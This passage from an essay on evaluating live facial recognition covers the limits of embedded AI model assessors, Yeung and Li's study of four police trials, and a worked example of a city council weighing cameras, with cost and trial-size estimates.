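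Apollo Research and Transluce are examining how models behave, not whether OpenAI should sell a model to a particular police force. If OpenAI cited their involvement as evidence that its models are generally safe, it would be treating their work as approval of uses they never examined. Stating in each report what the evaluation did and did not cover would make that harder.

The assessors also can't stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the plan to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and that METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Any qualified assessor would probably have some such ties, since few people understand these models and many of them know each other. The objection about authority is harder to answer,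 because bank supervisors work for a regulator. Embedded assessors can give the public better evidence, but a separate body with legal powers would have to decide what to do with it. That body would need money and expertise, and companies would lobby it.

### Trials on the street

Laboratory tests can't show whether facial recognition helps police in practice, so at some point somebody has to try it. A trial can harm people before anyone knows whether the system is useful, however, and it can make permanent use seem normal. The four trials that Yeung and Li studied had very different designs and outcomes:

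| Trial | Whom the cameras looked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| London, 2016–2019 | People on police watchlists | Police adopted the technology permanently in January 2020 |
| South Wales, 2017–2020 | People on police watchlists | The Court of Appeal ruled the deployments unlawful in 2020 |
| Berlin, 2017–2018 | Volunteers | The government decided not to install it immediately |
| Nice, 2019 | Volunteers | Officials announced plans for longer trials |

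Yeung and Li distinguish between functional performance (whether the software recognises faces in real conditions) and operational effectiveness (whether using it helps police achieve something). In the Berlin trial, volunteers carried transmitters, so researchers knew when the software had missed someone. In London, nobody could count the wanted people the software missed. However, the Berlin trial could not show whether the cameras would help police catch anyone.

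During the London trials, officers stopped people after alerts 27 times, and only ten of the matches were correct. In one case, five plain-clothes officers stopped a 14-year-old Black boy in school uniform after a false match. Police also fined a man for disorderly behaviour after he covered his face to avoid the cameras. The trials led to nine arrests, eight of them after the force enlarged its watchlist from about 250 people to more than 2,000.

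The Metropolitan Police did not refer to the findings of its own trials when it adopted the technology. Yeung and Li suspect that the force used the word "trial" to calm the public, and they warn of "show trials" that exist to legitimize a decision.

Yeung and Li's safeguards fall under three kinds of responsibility. To produce reliable evidence, police would state the purpose and measures of success beforehand. To treat people ethically, they would prevent harm and normally obtain informed consent. To act lawfully, they would establish their legal authority, decide who can be on the watchlist and train officers not to detain someone because of an alert alone. Police can't get consent from everyone on a busy street, so Yeung and Li also want advance consultation and a practical way for people to avoid the cameras.

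Yeung and Li adapt a sequence of tests from medicine. Police would start in a laboratory, move to volunteers in controlled field conditions, and only then look for real suspects under close supervision. Monitoring would continue after adoption. The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach by requiring a public authority to approve plans for testing many high-risk systems in real conditions. But the Act does not seem to require proof of real-world benefit, as the law does for new drugs, which they call a significant omission.

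These safeguards make trials slower and more expensive, and would prevent some from taking place. Yeung and Li accept these drawbacks because the technology is so intrusive, and they have considerable sympathy with people who want to ban it.

### A city considers live facial recognition

Suppose the police in a city of 300,000 people want to put cameras in the main shopping street. The city council could work through these questions in order:

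| Question | Evidence needed | Answer that would stop the process, even with a perfect accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whom will police look for, and why? | Written watchlist categories and the number of people in each | The list includes people for lawful protest, or has a category open to anyone |
| 2. Do police have legal authority? | Independent legal advice and a data protection assessment | The law does not clearly allow this use in this place |
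| 3. What harm could correct matches do? | An assessment that assumes no errors, and consultation with people who use the street | People cannot reach a clinic or place of worship without a scan |
| 4. Who could misuse the system, and what would it add to their existing tools? | A comparison of what they could do with and without it | The city cannot stop other agencies from using it to track residents |
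| 5. Would another method work as well? | Costs and results of ordinary police work | A less intrusive method finds the same people |
| 6. Is the software accurate and fair enough here? | Independent tests on similar images, with pass marks set in advance | None, because a perfect score answers this question |
| 7. Does a limited trial show a real benefit? | A comparison of deployments with and without cameras | The benefit is below the level the council set beforehand |
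| 8. Who can end the deployment later? | An expiry date and a separate body with access to the records | Only the police can stop it |

The council asks about accuracy sixth because it would waste money by testing software for a use it was going to reject. If the software fails this question, the process stops there too.

Suppose the police propose a watchlist of 3,000 people, of whom 150 are wanted for serious violent or sexual offences. The rest are wanted for minor offences or have attended past demonstrations. In answering the first question, the council limits the list to those 150 people. It also finds satisfactory answers to the next three questions.

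For the fifth question, the council needs to know how many wanted people the cameras might find. Each deployment scans 20,000 people. If wanted people are a tenth as likely as other residents to be in the street, an average of one of the 150 will walk past per deployment. British Transport Police spent about £18,000 per deployment in its London trial. At that price, each person found would cost about £22,000 with a TPIR of 80%, and still about £18,000 with perfect software. The council can compare these figures with what detectives spend to find similar suspects.

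With all 3,000 people on the list, the cameras would find 16 people per deployment at a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 80%, at a cost of about £1,100 per person found. The longer list looks twenty times as efficient, and the police may ask for it again, but most of the people it adds are those the council decided the cameras should not be used to find.

If the council goes ahead with the short list and the software passes its tests, it still needs a trial that can detect a benefit. Police could choose at random which days to switch the cameras on, and send the same number of officers on the other days. The number of deployments needed for each half of the comparison is roughly

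n = 7.84 × (a + b) / (b − a)²,

where a is the average number of arrests per deployment without cameras and b is the average with them. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Officers in the London rail trial made 13 arrests without a face match in 18 deployments, so a is about 0.72. If the cameras add 0.8 arrests, b is 1.52 and n is about 28.

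The city would therefore need 28 deployments with cameras, costing about £500,000 and scanning 560,000 faces, and another 28 without. The council might reasonably decide this is too much for the likely benefit. If it runs the trial, it could require police to remove the cameras at the end unless councillors vote to keep them. Otherwise an inconclusive trial could continue indefinitely, as British Transport Police's extension suggests.

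### Who has the authority to judge a purpose

Scientists at a measurement laboratory have no special expertise in deciding whom police should look for, and nobody elected them to do it. If NPL refused to test software for a lawful purpose that its staff disliked, it would be overruling ministers and councillors who answer to voters. Police and critics might also stop trusting its error rates, because they could no longer rule out political influence on the results.

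Most of the remedies above do not require evaluators to make that judgement. In the city example, elected councillors decide on the purpose. The laboratory only needs to check that somebody with authority has approved a written purpose, measure the system's errors under conditions that match that purpose, and state what the results leave out. University researchers already work this way when they get an ethics committee's approval before starting an experiment.

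Evaluators also sometimes judge a system's purpose without admitting it. Yeung and Li criticise a 2020 report in which NPL concluded from the London trials that live facial recognition would help "stop dangerous offenders and make London a safer place". The trials had no data on missed suspects and had not shown an effect on safety. NPL could have reported the alerts and arrests and left the conclusion to others, since an evaluator without the authority to call a use unacceptable has no authority to endorse it either.

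This division of work depends on a legitimate body making the decision. If a government wants to track a persecuted minority, its approval does not make the purpose acceptable, and a careful statement of scope won't protect anyone. An evaluator can then refuse to run the test, as a doctor can refuse to take part in an interrogation. Refusing requires no authority over the government, although the government may find another tester.
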